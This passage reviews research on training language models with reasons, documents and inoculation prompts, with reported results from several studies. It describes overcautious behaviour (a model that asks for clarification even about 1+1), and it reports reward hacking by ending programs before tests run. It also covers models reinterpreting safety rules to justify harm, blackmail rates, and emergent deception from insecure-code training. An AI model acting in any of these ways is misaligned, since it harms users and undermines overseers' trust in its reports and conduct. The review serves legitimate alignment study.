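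Adding reasons to a rule also makes the text longer and more specific. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules to match the second's length. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

Both additions lowered the rate of misaligned choices compared with the bare rules. Reasons had a clearer advantage on policy misuse, the researchers' term for cases where the model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

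| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is better evidence for reasons than the comparison of Claude's transcripts, because the length and the core rules were the same. For Qwen2.5, reasons removed nearly all of the misuse, while subrules removed less than half. But this result concerns how the models argued, which the researchers judged from the models' written reasoning. For good conduct overall, a developer who finds it hard to write reasons could get at least part of the benefit by writing more detailed rules.

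### Taught reasons and contrary examples

Researchers outside Anthropic have confirmed that documents can steer how a model interprets ambiguous demonstrations, but they found that the effect is fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. The model can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that ignores cost and favours the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives lead to the same crew.

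In tests where the motives called for different crews, the models mostly followed the motive they had read about. The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the demonstrations with examples that favoured the other motive.

| Motive in the documents | Choices that follow it, ambiguous demonstrations only | Choices that follow it, with 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

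As in Ludan and colleagues' experiments, a few counterexamples had a large effect. This is a serious problem for a developer, since real training data contain mistakes and training sometimes rewards conduct the developer doesn't want. Asking the model would not reveal the change. The two versions trained on the charter discussed and endorsed it about equally in ordinary chats, although one followed it in 90% of its choices and the other in 13%.

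Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect in a test on a version of Gemma 4. Documents about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34% after fine-tuning on ambiguous demonstrations, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without a chain of thought. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then picked the profitable crew anyway.

The documents' descriptions also helped less than the overall gains suggest with rules that the demonstrations left out. Only five of the charter's seven clauses came up in fine-tuning. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the other two from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with descriptions, so part of the improvement came from extra demonstrations. Most of these results come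 from a single training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods than theirs.

A team at Google DeepMind adapted both of Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on chats similar to the difficult advice improved the results on all four of its alignment tests. Training on documents improved most of them, but only after many weeks without success. The team found that having a model criticise and rewrite each example was probably the most important step, which agrees with Anthropic's result for step 6. The work replicates the recipe but doesn't test whether the reasons are what make it work, since the team didn't compare its chats with versions that lacked reasons.

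One of its failures shows how sensible examples can teach the wrong rule. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, and each training example showed a case where asking made sense. The rule "always ask" also fitted every example, and the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". The team later built a tool to find such patterns in its data before training.

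The evidence is also mixed on whether the effect of documents lasts. Anthropic's documents about its constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the improvement from such documents survived reinforcement learning. But according to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear when the model was later trained to reason. One difference is that the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment trained the model to be harmless, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents.

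### When the prompt supplies the reason

A prompt can also give the reason for a demonstration. In the best-known case, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user about it. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how these models then gave harmful or deceptive answers in contexts unrelated to code. As a control, Betley and colleagues changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

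The assistant's code was equally insecure in both cases, so the difference in results came from the request. But the educational purpose also changes the nature of the assistant's action. Giving someone insecure code without a warning is deceptive, while giving a teacher the example they asked for is helpful. The control therefore shows that a model takes the context of an action into account when it generalises. It doesn't show that a model would learn the same from a reason that explains an action without changing its nature.

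Inoculation prompting turns this into a method. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for or excuses the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested with no system prompt or an ordinary one, the models did not show the broad misalignment. But they had still learned the bad behaviour and tied it to certain contexts. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree.

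Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, give an account of why this works that doesn't require the model to understand a reason. In simplified form, let T* be the level of a trait that the training rewards, and T(M₀, C) the level that the untrained model M₀ already shows under prompt C. What remains to be learned is the difference:

gap = T* − T(M₀, C)

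Suppose every training example shows the bad behaviour, so T* is 100%. (The numbers are invented.) If the model behaves badly 5% of the time under an ordinary prompt, training has to raise the trait by 95 points, and some of that will carry over to other prompts. If an inoculation prompt already makes the model behave badly 80% of the time, only 20 points remain. This fits the researchers' finding that prompts which elicit the behaviour more strongly protect better. It also means a prompt may fail if the model refuses to follow it. In the misalignment experiments of *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the inoculation prompts often failed to produce the bad behaviour, perhaps because the models rejected harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings, which asked for a "villainous and wicked advisor", worked better.

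The same formula might explain an odd result from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues also trained on highly aligned responses preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and this reduced the model's misaligned choices further. The instruction gives no reason for good conduct, but it makes the untrained model behave worse. This widens the gap between the model's behaviour and the aligned response, so the model has more to learn.

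### The same reason in a prompt and in documents

Jose and Stastny, who worked at Redwood Research, compared giving a model a reason in the prompt with giving it much the same reason in documents. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The model could earn the reward by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Researchers call this reward hacking, and models that learn it can become misaligned in other ways.

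Some runs used an inoculation prompt with the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models in these runs learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat. For other runs, the researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model accepted this view, defended it in debates, and judged its own cheating more favourably.

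The documents did not protect the model from becoming misaligned. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. The documents had already raised one of the measures before any reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded it.

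Other documents did change what the model learned from cheating. The researchers wrote about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these and then on the programming problems cited consequences more often when explaining its moral choices, whereas cheating without the documents did not have this effect. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding one that pretraining already established, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This would also fit the cheese experiment, because a model has little prior reason to connect cream cheese with either affordability or patriotism.

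The explanation is tentative because it rests on one model and one set of programming problems, and because the documents were few compared with the pretraining data. The prompt's benefit may not carry over to other models either. Jose and Stastny cite researchers at the UK AI Security Institute who tried to reproduce the earlier results on reward hacking and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tested.
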